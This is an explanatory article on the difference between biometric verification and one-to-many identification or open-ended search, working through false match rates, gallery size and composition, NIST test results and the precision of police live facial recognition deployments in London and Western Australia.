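# Verification and open-ended search as a dividing line in AI risk

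## Confirming a claim and searching for an answer

People use AI systems that match, recognise or monitor to check a stated claim, such as whether a traveller is the woman named in the passport she is holding. They also use them to search for an answer that nobody has supplied, such as who the man in a photo is. Engineers in biometrics, the automated recognition of people from their bodies or behaviour, call the first task verification and the second identification. The same division appears in camera surveillance, in the use of language models to find people, and in the monitoring of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. If this division marks a real difference in risk, then as a rule of thumb, anyone who builds, buys or regulates these systems should allow checks more freely than searches.

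### One photo, four uses

A woman's phone holds a template, a set of numbers computed from her face when she set up the device. On Apple devices, a protected processor compares each new scan with the template and unlocks the phone if they match. After five failed attempts, the phone requires a passcode, according to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*.

An airport gate similarly tests a claim supplied by the traveller's passport. Its camera and software check whether she matches the passport photo, as a British government guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), explains.

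In a live police deployment, by contrast, a camera on a van or lamppost films passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police or courts want to find. The woman has shown no document and given no name. If her face resembles an entry closely enough, the software alerts a nearby officer, who compares the two images and decides whether to approach her.

Suppose a stranger uploads her picture to a face search engine. PimEyes, a commercial site, returns pictures of similar-looking people from around the web, and subscribers can open the source pages, according to a guide by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat. In *'Too dangerous'*, Allyn (2023) showed the results for a photo of himself, including images he had not known were online. Clearview AI sells a similar service to police and other government agencies. Its results link each public photo to the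 social network profile or website where it appeared, according to Fortune (2020).

The phone and the passport gate perform **verification**, which tests one claim named in advance, here that a face matches one enrolled photo. Engineers write this as one-to-one, or 1:1. The police camera performs **identification**, which compares one sample with every entry in a list to find whose it is, if anyone's. This is written as one-to-many, or 1:N, where N is the number of entries. The stored records that a search runs against are called the **gallery**, so a watchlist is a gallery of wanted people. The stranger is conducting an **open-ended search**, which either has no fixed list of answers or looks for something not specified in advance.

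PimEyes and Clearview also run on databases, so a stranger's search is technically 1:N with an enormous N. But nobody chose whom to include in these databases. A person's presence depends on what she, her friends or a local newspaper happened to post, and the entries are photos and web pages, not named records. The search returns material from which the user works out her identity and much else about her.

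The word "claim" raises another difficulty. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international vocabulary standard for biometrics, defines verification as confirming a claim through comparison, but the claim can be as loose as that someone is somewhere in the database, or nowhere in it. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a large evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a watchlist check involves an implicit claim not to be enrolled. A search with a crime-scene photo involves no claim, only an inquiry. If such loose claims are enough, almost any search can be called verification, since "who is this?" is easy to rephrase as "this is nobody on our list". Verification remains distinct from search only if the claim has to pick out one record before the comparison starts. European Union law has its own definitions.

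### Between a check and a search

Many systems fall between the phone and the face search engine, including one run by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that inspects travellers. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2025), CBP builds galleries from the passenger lists of upcoming flights and voyages, using photos the government already holds from passports, visas and earlier crossings. A camera photographs the traveller, and software searches the gallery for a match. Where CBP has no passenger list, as for people crossing the land border on foot, it compares the live photo with the traveller's own document when it can.

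CBP calls the whole system the Traveler Verification Service, but strictly only the pedestrian check is verification. An arriving air passenger doesn't need to have her passport scanned, because the system uses her face to retrieve her record, which is identification. This is a mild form of identification, because the list for one airliner holds only a few hundred people and nearly everyone at the gate is on it.

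So the four uses of the photo are points on a scale, and the most obvious thing that changes along it is the number of alternatives. The passport gate compares a face with one photo. The UK's Police National Database, which police search for suspects after a crime, holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Clearview's collection contains more than 70 billion public images, according to Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*.

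A system's place on the scale depends on whether the searcher knows that the answer is in the gallery, as well as on the gallery's size. Software might do identical work on a passenger list and a watchlist of 300 names each, but almost every traveller at the gate is on the passenger list, while almost nobody who walks past a police van is on the watchlist.

The last difference is how much of the question the user fixes before searching. Face unlock on a phone always checks for the same person. With a watchlist, the user chooses the names in advance but doesn't know which passer-by, if any, will match one. With a crime-scene photo, the user has a picture of the person and searches for the name. On the open web, the question can also change during the search. Fortune noted that police who find a suspect through Clearview can go on to build a profile from what people have posted about him, which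 extends the search from who he is to whatever can be found out about him.

### When the answer may not be there

A search is **closed-set** if the right answer is certain to be in the gallery, and **open-set** if it may not be. NIST gives two examples of closed-set searches, both unusual: identifying passengers on a cruise ship that has enrolled all of them, and identifying air-crash victims from dental records. Almost all other searches are open-set, since some people who apply for a driving licence have never held one, and some people under arrest have never been arrested before.

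The difference changes what counts as a good answer. With a closed set, the software can always return the closest entry, and it is right if that entry is the person in the photo. With an open set, the correct response to many searches is an empty list, so software that always returns its closest entry will be wrong every time the person is absent. NIST complained in 2019 that too many academic benchmarks ran only closed-set searches and counted how often the right person came top, which does not measure whether the software can recognise that somebody is not in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) makes the same complaint and connects it with false arrests in which the person in the photo was not in the gallery.

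### Thresholds and errors

Face recognition software computes a score for how similar two faces are, and somebody has to choose a **threshold**, the score above which the system reports a match. Some British police forces use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 for live cameras, according to POST. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong alerts but lets more wanted people walk past. Even in verification, a confirmed claim means only that the score met the threshold, and ISO/IEC note that confirmation does not determine whether the claim is true.

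Investigators often set the threshold to zero, so the system returns a **candidate list** of the top-ranked results, whether or not any of them is correct. A person then has to review the list every time. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology for Certain Traveler and Noncitizen Identity Verification* (2021) describes verification as yielding a match or no match, and an identification search as yielding possible matches ranked by similarity. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, returning a candidate list is not yet an identification decision.

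A system with a threshold can make two kinds of error. The first is a **false match**, in which the system reports that two different people are the same. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of single comparisons between different people that produce a false match. Apple gives a roughly similar figure for Face ID, saying that a random person has less than a 1 in 1 million chance of unlocking someone else's phone. The chance is higher for twins and for siblings who look like the owner, so the rate depends on whose faces are compared. For searches, testers use the false positive identification rate (FPIR), which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return someone. Most search software runs N one-to-one comparisons, so a simple formula often links the two rates, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains.

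A **missed match** is the opposite error, in which the system fails to report the right record even though it is there. Among searches for people who are in the gallery, the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share that fail to return them.

A hypothetical example illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a police camera in an afternoon, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and every alert for a listed person points to the right entry.

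| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| No alert | 4 | 9,956 | 9,960 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The **base rate** is how common the thing sought is among the cases examined, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. **Recall** is the share of the cases sought that the system correctly finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The other four people are missed matches, so the FNIR is 20%. The FPIR is the share of unlisted people who trigger an alert, here 24 of 9,980, or about 0.24%. **Precision** is the share of positive results that are correct, here 16 of 40, or 40%. An officer who receives an alert needs the precision rather than the FPIR, because precision measures how often alerts are correct.

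The same terms apply to a passport gate, but there a match helps the traveller, and a false match lets an impostor through. On the street, a match works against the person identified, so a false match sends an officer towards an innocent person. Two systems with equal error rates can therefore harm quite different people.

### The same questions about conduct

Face recognition is the clearest case, because a person either is or is not in the gallery. Surveillance of behaviour is less uniform. One camera record can settle whether a particular car entered the car park on Tuesday, but the question of whether anyone there is behaving suspiciously has no list of possible answers, and someone has to decide what suspicious behaviour looks like. The same difference arises in monitoring an AI agent. A complete log will show whether the agent opened a particular file. Finding out whether it is doing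 anything wrong requires searching everything it did for faults that people may not have thought to describe. Checking its actions against a list of forbidden ones falls in between, and works much like checking faces against a watchlist.

### Three claims to test

The case for treating verification and search differently rests on three claims, and they can fail separately.

Search makes more errors than verification because every extra face in a gallery is another chance for an accidental resemblance. A fair comparison has to test the two under the same conditions. If verification uses a posed passport photo and search uses a blurred frame from a security camera, a gap in accuracy may come from the image quality rather than the type of task.

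A match found by searching is weaker evidence than a match that confirms a claim, even when the error rates are the same. Someone who unlocks a phone with their face is also holding the phone, and a traveller at a gate is also carrying the passport. After a search, resemblance may be the only thing that connects the person with the question. The base rate also matters, and it can favour a search. When the search covers a cruise ship's passenger list, for example, the person being identified is almost certainly on the list.

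Search is easier to abuse than verification. Greater accuracy doesn't prevent the abuse, because a stalker who wants a stranger's name is better served by a search engine that never errs. Someone who can only verify must already have a candidate in mind, which limits what he can learn. That limit is weaker if he can try one candidate after another, which a phone prevents by requiring a passcode after five failures. A narrow check can still do harm. For example, an employer who makes staff pass a face check to start a shift can shut out anyone the software fails to match.

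## How errors grow with the number of comparisons

In NIST's tests, the risk of a false match often grows more slowly than simple arithmetic predicts as a gallery gains records. A bad photo can cause more errors than a large gallery.

### From one comparison to millions

Take a woman who is not in the gallery, and software that compares her photo with every record in turn. Each comparison has a probability FMR of producing a false match, and so a probability of 1 − FMR of producing none. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N of them produce no false match is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself N times. In every other case the search wrongly returns somebody, which gives NIST's formula for the false positive identification rate:

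FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, two false matches rarely occur in the same search, and the formula reduces to FPIR ≈ N × FMR. Doubling the gallery then doubles the share of these searches that return a stranger.

The table applies the formula to an FMR of one in a million, roughly what Apple gives for Face ID.

| Records in gallery (N) | Average false matches per search | FPIR |
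|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 420 | 0.00042 | 0.04% |
| 16,800 | 0.0168 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | over 99.99% |

At a million records, the average search produces one false match, but the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 63% because some searches produce several false matches and others none. At 12 million, a search for someone who isn't in the database is almost certain to return a stranger, so a threshold that is strict enough for a phone is too loose for a national database.

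Anyone who runs a large search therefore has to choose a tolerable FPIR and divide it by N to get the required FMR. To hold the FPIR at 0.3% with 12 million records, the FMR has to be 0.003 ÷ 12,000,000, or about 2.5 in ten billion, which is 4,000 times stricter than one in a million.

Good software can reach such rates on good photos. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) ran 331,201 searches for people who were not in a gallery of 12 million mugshots, or almost 4 trillion comparisons. They calculated that a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.25% meant about 828 false positives, or one false match in roughly 5 billion comparisons.

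Published 1:1 results rarely cover rates this low, so they are a poor guide to how the same software would perform in a large search. ROC, which sells face recognition, argued in a 2025 presentation that 1:1 tests should start reporting results at FMRs of one in 10 million and one in 100 million, though it conceded that such tests would need a lot of data.

### Where the formula fails

The formula applies only to software that makes N separate comparisons, and NIST notes that a significant minority of search software works differently. False positives occur when non-matching faces score above the threshold, and the highest non-matching score tends to be higher in a larger gallery. Some algorithms adjust their scores to counteract this, so the FPIR stays flat as the gallery grows and the owner doesn't have to raise the threshold. The formula would badly overstate the false positives of such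 a system. However, lowering scores in a large gallery works much like raising the threshold, so the adjustment probably makes some true matches fail too.

The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, which they aren't. If a man's brother is in the gallery, a false match is far more likely than the average FMR suggests, and a larger gallery is more likely to contain the brother. Grother, Ngan and Watson describe a test of this kind in their *NIST Symposium* slides. They placed Mei Ngan's photo in a gallery with 12 million mugshots and searched with a photo of her sister. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, with a weak score. A candidate list would have shown her at the top, though a threshold could have screened her out.

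Identical twins are harder to screen out, and they make up about 0.7% of the US population, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the NIST scientist who leads many of these tests. He lists twins and siblings among the reasons some wrong matches in a 12-million-person gallery score as highly as right ones. Another reason is clerical error. Some people are in the database under two identities, so a match counted as false may be correct.

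The simple product N × FMR is less affected by these complications than the full formula. It gives the average number of false matches per search even when the comparisons aren't independent, provided that the FMR is the true average for that gallery. The FPIR can't exceed this average. However, the product doesn't show how unevenly false matches are distributed among the people searched. Someone with three cousins in the gallery may match all of them, while someone who resembles nobody there may have no false matches.

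### Who is in the gallery

Strangers also match more often when they share a sex, an age group or a region of origin. NIST therefore extends the formula to galleries made up of different groups. For a person from a given group, searched against n₁ records from group 1 and n₂ from group 2:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR₁)^n₁ × (1 − FMR₂)^n₂ ≈ n₁ × FMR₁ + n₂ × FMR₂

Here FMR₁ and FMR₂ are the false match rates between that person's group and groups 1 and 2. The approximation holds when both products are small.

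Grother gives real rates for one algorithm and for men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold meant to produce an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000. Two different men born in Poland falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550. A man born in Poland and one born in Ghana matched once in a million comparisons or less. Suppose that a gallery holds 200 such men, and that the rate between the two groups is exactly one in a million. Searches for men who are not in it would then give these results:

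| Born in Poland / Ghana in gallery | FPIR, man born in Poland | FPIR, man born in Ghana |
|---|---:|---:|
| 180 / 20 | 0.75% | 1.3% |
| 100 / 100 | 0.43% | 6.3% |
| 20 / 180 | 0.10% | 11.0% |

The original formula, with the overall FMR, predicts 0.6% for every cell. The gallery is the same size in each row, yet the risk to a man born in Ghana rises more than eightfold as men like him make up more of the gallery. A real search would use a much stricter threshold, which would lower all these figures. But a group that police arrest more often would still have more mugshots in the gallery for its members to falsely match. If police also search for members of that group more often, the number of false positives rises further.

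Even if software had equal error rates for every group, a person's risk of a false match could still depend on the gallery's composition. If false matches happened only within groups, and equally often in each, the risk would depend on how many members of the person's own group were in the gallery. Composition stops mattering only when any two strangers are equally likely to match, regardless of their groups. NIST says that specialists widely consider this true of fingerprints and irises.

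The size of the gaps between groups is in dispute. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, used NIST's figures for ten leading algorithms. On average, false matches were about 23 times as common among West Africans as among Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common among women as among men. The review warns that wrongly labelled photos may inflate these ratios, since a photo filed under the wrong name looks like a false match. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told its authors that the difference between racial groups in practice was closer to a factor of 1.5. He has a commercial interest in a low figure, and NIST's figures come from photos of roughly passport-check quality, so neither number establishes how large the gap is with security cameras.

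### What a stricter threshold costs

When an operator raises the threshold to reduce false positives, some searches rank the right record first but discard it because its score is too low. Grother and colleagues found thousands of such cases among their mugshot searches.

With no threshold, the best algorithms in the researchers' 2021 tests failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of 12 million people. When the researchers allowed only one false positive per thousand searches for absent people, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in the gallery, and all the other leading algorithms missed more than 8%. The best two algorithms' miss rate stayed fairly low until the threshold cut false positives to about one in 400 searches, and then it rose steeply. By that point, the scores of true matches affected by ageing or a poor photo overlapped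 with the scores of twins and lookalikes, so no threshold could separate them.

With a larger gallery, keeping the false positive rate fixed means missing more people, but the misses grow more slowly than the gallery. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) simulated passengers boarding 567 flights, each with a gallery of 420 people, and then repeated the simulation with galleries of 42,000, as at a central airport checkpoint. In both cases they set the threshold so that one in 3,333 searches for people outside the gallery would wrongly return a match. The share of travellers the software missed was often about three times as high with the larger gallery. It rose from 0.13% to 0.61% for the algorithm that did best on single flights, and from 0.18% to 0.43% for another.

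This is close to a fair test of gallery size, because the software, the type of photo and the permitted FPIR stayed the same. If the researchers had kept the threshold fixed, false positives would have risen a hundredfold, according to the formula. Raising the threshold avoided this but increased misses two- to fivefold for these two algorithms, from a very low base. The choice of algorithm had a larger effect than the hundredfold increase in gallery size. So did storing several earlier photos of each traveller where they existed, which cut the best algorithm's misses on single flights from 0.13% to 0.02%.

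Users can also set the threshold wrongly. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, once used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of the US Congress with a gallery of mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that the ACLU used the default threshold of 80%, while Amazon said its documentation recommended 99% for police work. Amazon also suggested that the gallery's racial composition might have skewed the results. The percentages are easy to misread. Grother and colleagues stress that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that two photos show the same person.

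### Searching without a threshold

A candidate list always includes somebody, so its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% at any gallery size, as NIST pointed out in 2019. The formula for false positives is therefore no longer useful, and the remaining measure of the software is how often the list includes the right person when he is in the gallery.

By that measure, searches are very accurate. In NIST's 2019 tests, the two best algorithms left the right person out of the top 50 in fewer than 0.1% of searches of 12 million people. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported on a March 2025 update, which used poorer webcam photos to search 1.6 million mugshots. Even the system in 11th place ranked the right person first 99.93% of the time.

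A sales brochure could describe that system as 99.93% accurate, but the figure covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. A detective could easily misread it as meaning that the top candidate is almost certainly the culprit. Grother says in his talk that face search will succeed 100% of the time under several conditions, one of which is that the person is in the gallery. An investigator usually can't know beforehand whether that condition holds.

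According to NIST, for at least 5% of the images in the 2019 tests, software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one. A human reviewer then had to decide, which is practical for a single crime-scene photo. A system that runs thousands of searches an hour has no reviewer, so it has to use a score threshold and miss the true matches that fall below it.

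### Measured accuracy

The table gives the best results on posed photos in several NIST tests. The Federation of American Scientists reports the 2025 and 2026 figures, and the others come from the two 2021 studies.

| Task | Photos | Gallery | Permitted false matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1:1, January 2025 | High-quality frontal | – | FMR 0.003% | 0.13% |
| 1:1, March 2026 | Mugshots | – | FMR 0.0001% | 0.2% |
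| 1:N, 2021 | Airport entry and exit | 42,000 | FPIR 0.03% | 0.43% |
| 1:N, 2025 | Mugshots | 1.6 million | FPIR 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 1:N, 2021 | Mugshots | 12 million | FPIR 0.1% | 3–5% |

The 2025 search of 1.6 million mugshots missed fewer people than the 2026 one-to-one check, although it needed a far lower FMR. By the formula, an FPIR of 0.3% over 1.6 million records requires an FMR of about one in 530 million, compared with one in a million for the check. If everything else were equal, software that simply makes N comparisons couldn't miss fewer people at a stricter threshold, so the photos, the algorithms or the scoring method must differ between the tests. Although these differences mean the table doesn't show that searching is easier than checking, it does show that a search can be more accurate than a check under favourable conditions. This is a problem for any rule that treats every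 search as unreliable.

Performance at 12 million has probably improved since 2021, given that the best algorithm's misses at 1.6 million fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. NIST still runs the larger test, and the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it came first. However, the number of people the winner missed can't be determined from a ranking.

In a 2026 example, Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search it with later and worse photos. The algorithms ranked him first, with high scores, when given a 2021 driving licence photo and even a 2014 picture in full profile. They failed on a few other photos, including one for which his portrait was not among the top 50 results.

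Buyers don't necessarily get the best software. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one newcomer's best rank in any category of NIST's 1:1 test in March 2026 was 112th among more than 350 algorithms. At a false match rate of one in a million, it missed 1.08% of matches between border photos, or about one in 93. That is a respectable result, but a traveller would notice the difference between that and one failure in 500 attempts.

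### Kiosks and moving crowds

The tests above mostly use photos of people who stood still and faced the camera. A self-service kiosk is only slightly less controlled, but travellers look down at the screen, and the edge of the picture may cut off part of the face. In the 2021 mugshot study, Grother and colleagues also searched with kiosk photos and found error rates often above 20%, even with the more accurate algorithms.

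Newer software performs better. According to a review by the Federation of American Scientists, the system that is best at identifying mugshots now misses about one person in 500 on that task, but about one in 30 when it searches visa photos with a kiosk photo. The review describes this increase, which it puts at about 18-fold, as fairly typical. Changing the type of photo can therefore reduce accuracy more than the hundredfold change in gallery size did in the airport study.

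Tests on video of people who are not posing support the same conclusion. For *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) reran footage from a 2015 test through algorithms submitted in 2024. The table gives the total number of false positives that the threshold allowed across all the footage of each scene.

| Scene | Gallery | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
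|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | under 0.5% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | under 0.5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The boarding gate, where people walk towards one camera, had one of the two largest galleries and almost no misses. The television footage had one of the smallest galleries and the most misses, even with a hundred false positives allowed. The celebrities in it often had their heads turned away, and the gallery photos were just as informal. The scenes differ in length and in permitted false positives, so the table can't isolate the effect of gallery size, but gallery size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

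Accuracy also depends on distance. Hom and colleagues used long lenses, cooperative subjects and a gallery of 48,000, and found that recognition was possible at 300 metres even through turbulent air, but that accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

Poor images increase false matches as well as misses, which makes the formula's main input, the false match rate (FMR), unreliable. Grother shows an example in which a face of only 32 by 24 pixels received a high score against a different person. He also reports that false match rates rise as heads turn away from the camera. Operators who measure the FMR on passport photos, multiply it by the size of a watchlist and install the system in a street may therefore get many more false alerts than they calculated. They may not find out, because, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, researchers have no large collections of street images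 with known identities and demographic details. Police trials provide some evidence, but usually with far fewer people.

### Fingerprints and irises

Comparing faces with other biometrics suggests how much of the error comes from searching and how much from faces. A single fingerprint is not obviously more accurate than a posed photo. In NIST's *MINEX III Compliant Submissions*, updated in November 2026, the best one-finger miss rate is 0.18% at a false match rate of one in 10,000. The best mugshot check has about the same miss rate at a false match rate a hundred times lower, although the two tests are too different for a strict comparison.

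Fingerprint searches gain their advantage from using several fingers. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports that NIST has restarted its fingerprint search tests after 13 years, with separate tests for index fingers and for all ten fingers. With index fingers and a gallery of 1.6 million, the vendor Idemia had a miss rate of 0.03% at an FPIR of 0.1% or lower, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark* reports that by May 2026, two participants had reached zero misses at the same FPIR using flat prints of the fingers and thumbs. These results fit the 2021 mugshot study, which reported that ten-finger searches could reach very low false positive rates but the face algorithms it tested could not.

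The effect of extra information is even clearer in iris recognition, where the same test covers one eye and two. On a page updated in May 2026, NIST gives results for one algorithm and a gallery of 500,000 people. With one eye, cutting the FPIR from 1% to 0.1% raised the miss rate from 1.2% to 11.3%. With both eyes, the same change raised it only from 0.51% to 0.61%. Using a second eye prevented almost all of the increase in misses, with the gallery size unchanged.

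Even irises may not be as independent as the formula requires. The same page cites John Daugman, a pioneer of iris recognition, who found a small correlation between twins' irises using the traditional matching method. He has since reported a much stronger correlation for at least some newer deep-learning methods.

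## What a positive result is worth

How far to trust a match depends on both the software's error rate and what share of the people who pass the camera are on the list. With the same software and error rate, an alert can be almost certainly right in one place and probably wrong in another.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The rule is:

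odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a police camera, the claim is that a passer-by is on the watchlist and the result is an alert, so the likelihood ratio is the recall divided by the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

In the hypothetical example from the first section, the odds that a given passer-by is listed are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499, before any alert. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.0024, or about 333. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 2 to 3 after an alert, which matches the 40% precision found earlier by counting. The same software would have a precision of 87% if 200 of the 10,000 people were listed, and 6% if only two were.

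The same rule applies to verification, and usually helps it. Suppose that a passport gate has mediocre software, which accepts one impostor in 1,000 and rejects one honest traveller in 100, and that one traveller in 10,000 carries somebody else's passport. Out of a million travellers, the gate accepts about 990,000 honest ones and, on average, 0.1 impostors. A match is almost always right, mainly because nearly every traveller is honest.

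The gate's rejections are much less reliable. It turns away about 10,000 honest travellers and 100 impostors, so 99% of the people it rejects are honest. A border guard who treated every rejection as a caught impostor would be wrong more often than an officer who trusted every alert in the street example. Low base rates are therefore a problem for checks as well as searches.

### Streets and railway stations in London

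London's Metropolitan Police runs one of the largest live face recognition programmes for which figures are available. Its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 gives 3,147,436 faces scanned and 2,077 alerts. Ten people triggered false alerts, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). That is 3.2 false alerts per million faces, and a precision of about 99.5%.

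British Transport Police began a trial of facial recognition at London stations in February 2026. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch is a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, but a police spokesperson quoted by Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, also said in August that no alert had led to a confirmed match. One false alert in 330,000 faces is 3.0 per million, almost the same as the Met's rate, yet the precision was zero.

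Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the count had passed 500,000 faces by the end of the first six months, still with a single false match. That lowers the false match rate to about two per million. British Transport Police has since extended the trial to November and into Underground stations, according to its *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* (2026).

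One alert is very little evidence about an error rate. At 95% confidence, one false alert in 500,000 faces is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 20 million to one in 90,000. The precision is just as uncertain, since even a system whose alerts were right 90% of the time would have a 10% chance of its first alert being false.

The difference in false alert rates between the two deployments could easily be chance, but the absence of correct alerts on the railway is much stronger evidence of a real difference. The Met had one correct alert for about every 1,500 faces. At that rate, the railway cameras would have produced about 330 correct alerts from 500,000 faces, but they produced none. Their true rate of finding someone on the list is therefore unlikely to be above six per million faces, roughly a hundredth of the Met's.

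The railway cameras may have found nobody because hardly anyone on the watchlist passed them. Transport for London (2026), which runs the Underground, describes the list as limited to people linked to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. The software may instead have missed listed people who did pass. The force told Jaffer that it had deliberately set a high threshold to avoid misidentifying people. During the deployments, its officers also arrested four people wanted by other forces, none of them through a face match. Some wanted people were evidently in the stations, but they may not have been on this list.

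The number of correct alerts depends on the base rate multiplied by the recall, so the figures can't separate the two explanations. They can show how much the base rate matters. Suppose that the Met's cameras have a recall of 80%, which street figures alone cannot establish because nobody counts the listed people who walk past unnoticed. With a false alert rate of 3.2 per million, the likelihood ratio is about 250,000, and an alert would then deserve this much confidence:

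| Share of passers-by on the watchlist | Precision |
|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% |

On this assumption, about one in 1,200 of the faces the Met scanned belonged to someone on the list. That is a high proportion for a street crowd, and it helps explain why nearly all the alerts were correct. The same arithmetic limits screening for terrorists and for intruders in computer networks, where the base rate can be far lower.

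The Met's trial in Croydon, south London, is a closer comparison to the railway because it scanned about as many people. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026), more than 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras there between October 2025 and March 2026, with one false alert and 173 arrests. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the Met has not released the full evaluation, so outsiders can't check the false-alert figure.

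The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment separately, so it can be used to partly check the claim. It has 12 entries for Croydon's North End between January and March, with 161 alerts and one confirmed false alert. The list agrees with the claim, though it covers only half the trial and the force compiled it.

### Newer and larger counts

The same list extends to 16 October 2026. Its rows add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts, though a few rows contain inconsistent numbers. The false alert rate is 3.7 per million faces and the precision is about 99.4%, so the 2025 results were not due to luck. The watchlists held roughly 15,000 to 19,000 entries, so the formula in the previous section gives about one false match in five billion comparisons.

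About 50 of the alerts are listed as true but unconfirmed, while the column for unconfirmed false alerts contains only zeros. The force apparently counted every doubtful alert as true. Even if all 50 were wrong, the precision would still be nearly 98%, so this choice barely affects the result. It would matter more in a deployment with few alerts.

Western Australia's police finished a five-month facial recognition trial at the end of October 2026. They scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and received nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Alerts also led officers to 146 registered sex offenders and 10 people in need of a welfare check. If each of these outcomes came from a separate correct alert, the precision was about 97%.

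| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 3.2 | 99.5% |
| Met, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,880 | 17 | 3.7 | 99.4% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | about 2 | 0% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | about 287 | 9 | 6.5 | about 97% |

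The railway trial had the worst precision of the four deployments, but it would rank first by the rate that police forces usually publish because it had the fewest false alerts per face.

### One in 300,000 and one in 200

The Met describes its 2025 results as a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is 10 false alerts divided by 3,147,436 faces. A critic could divide the same 10 false alerts by the total of 2,077 alerts and say, also correctly, that about one alert in every 200 was false.

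The figures are useful to different people. A woman about to walk past the cameras wants to know how likely they are to flag her by mistake, which is about one in 315,000 on average. An officer who has just received an alert wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is one in 208. If the Met moved its cameras to a place where nobody on the watchlist ever went, the 0.0003% could stay the same while every alert became false.

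The choice of denominator is also disputed in Australia. Western Australia's police divide nine incorrect alerts by 1.38 million scans to get an error rate of 0.00065%. Bot Mutiny reports that the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia objects to this calculation. Dividing by the estimated number of alerts instead gives a rate of about 3%, nearly 5,000 times higher.

Even the figure of one in 200 measures only whether the software matched the right person to the list. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most people flagged by the Met's cameras were not wanted for arrest. The Met made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, and its list also includes people under court-imposed conditions, such as sex offenders whom officers may want to check on. In Brixton on 14 May 2026, the cameras produced 25 alerts, all confirmed as true, and officers took no action on eight. An alert that is 99.5% reliable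 as evidence that someone is on the list may be less than 50% reliable as evidence that they should be arrested.

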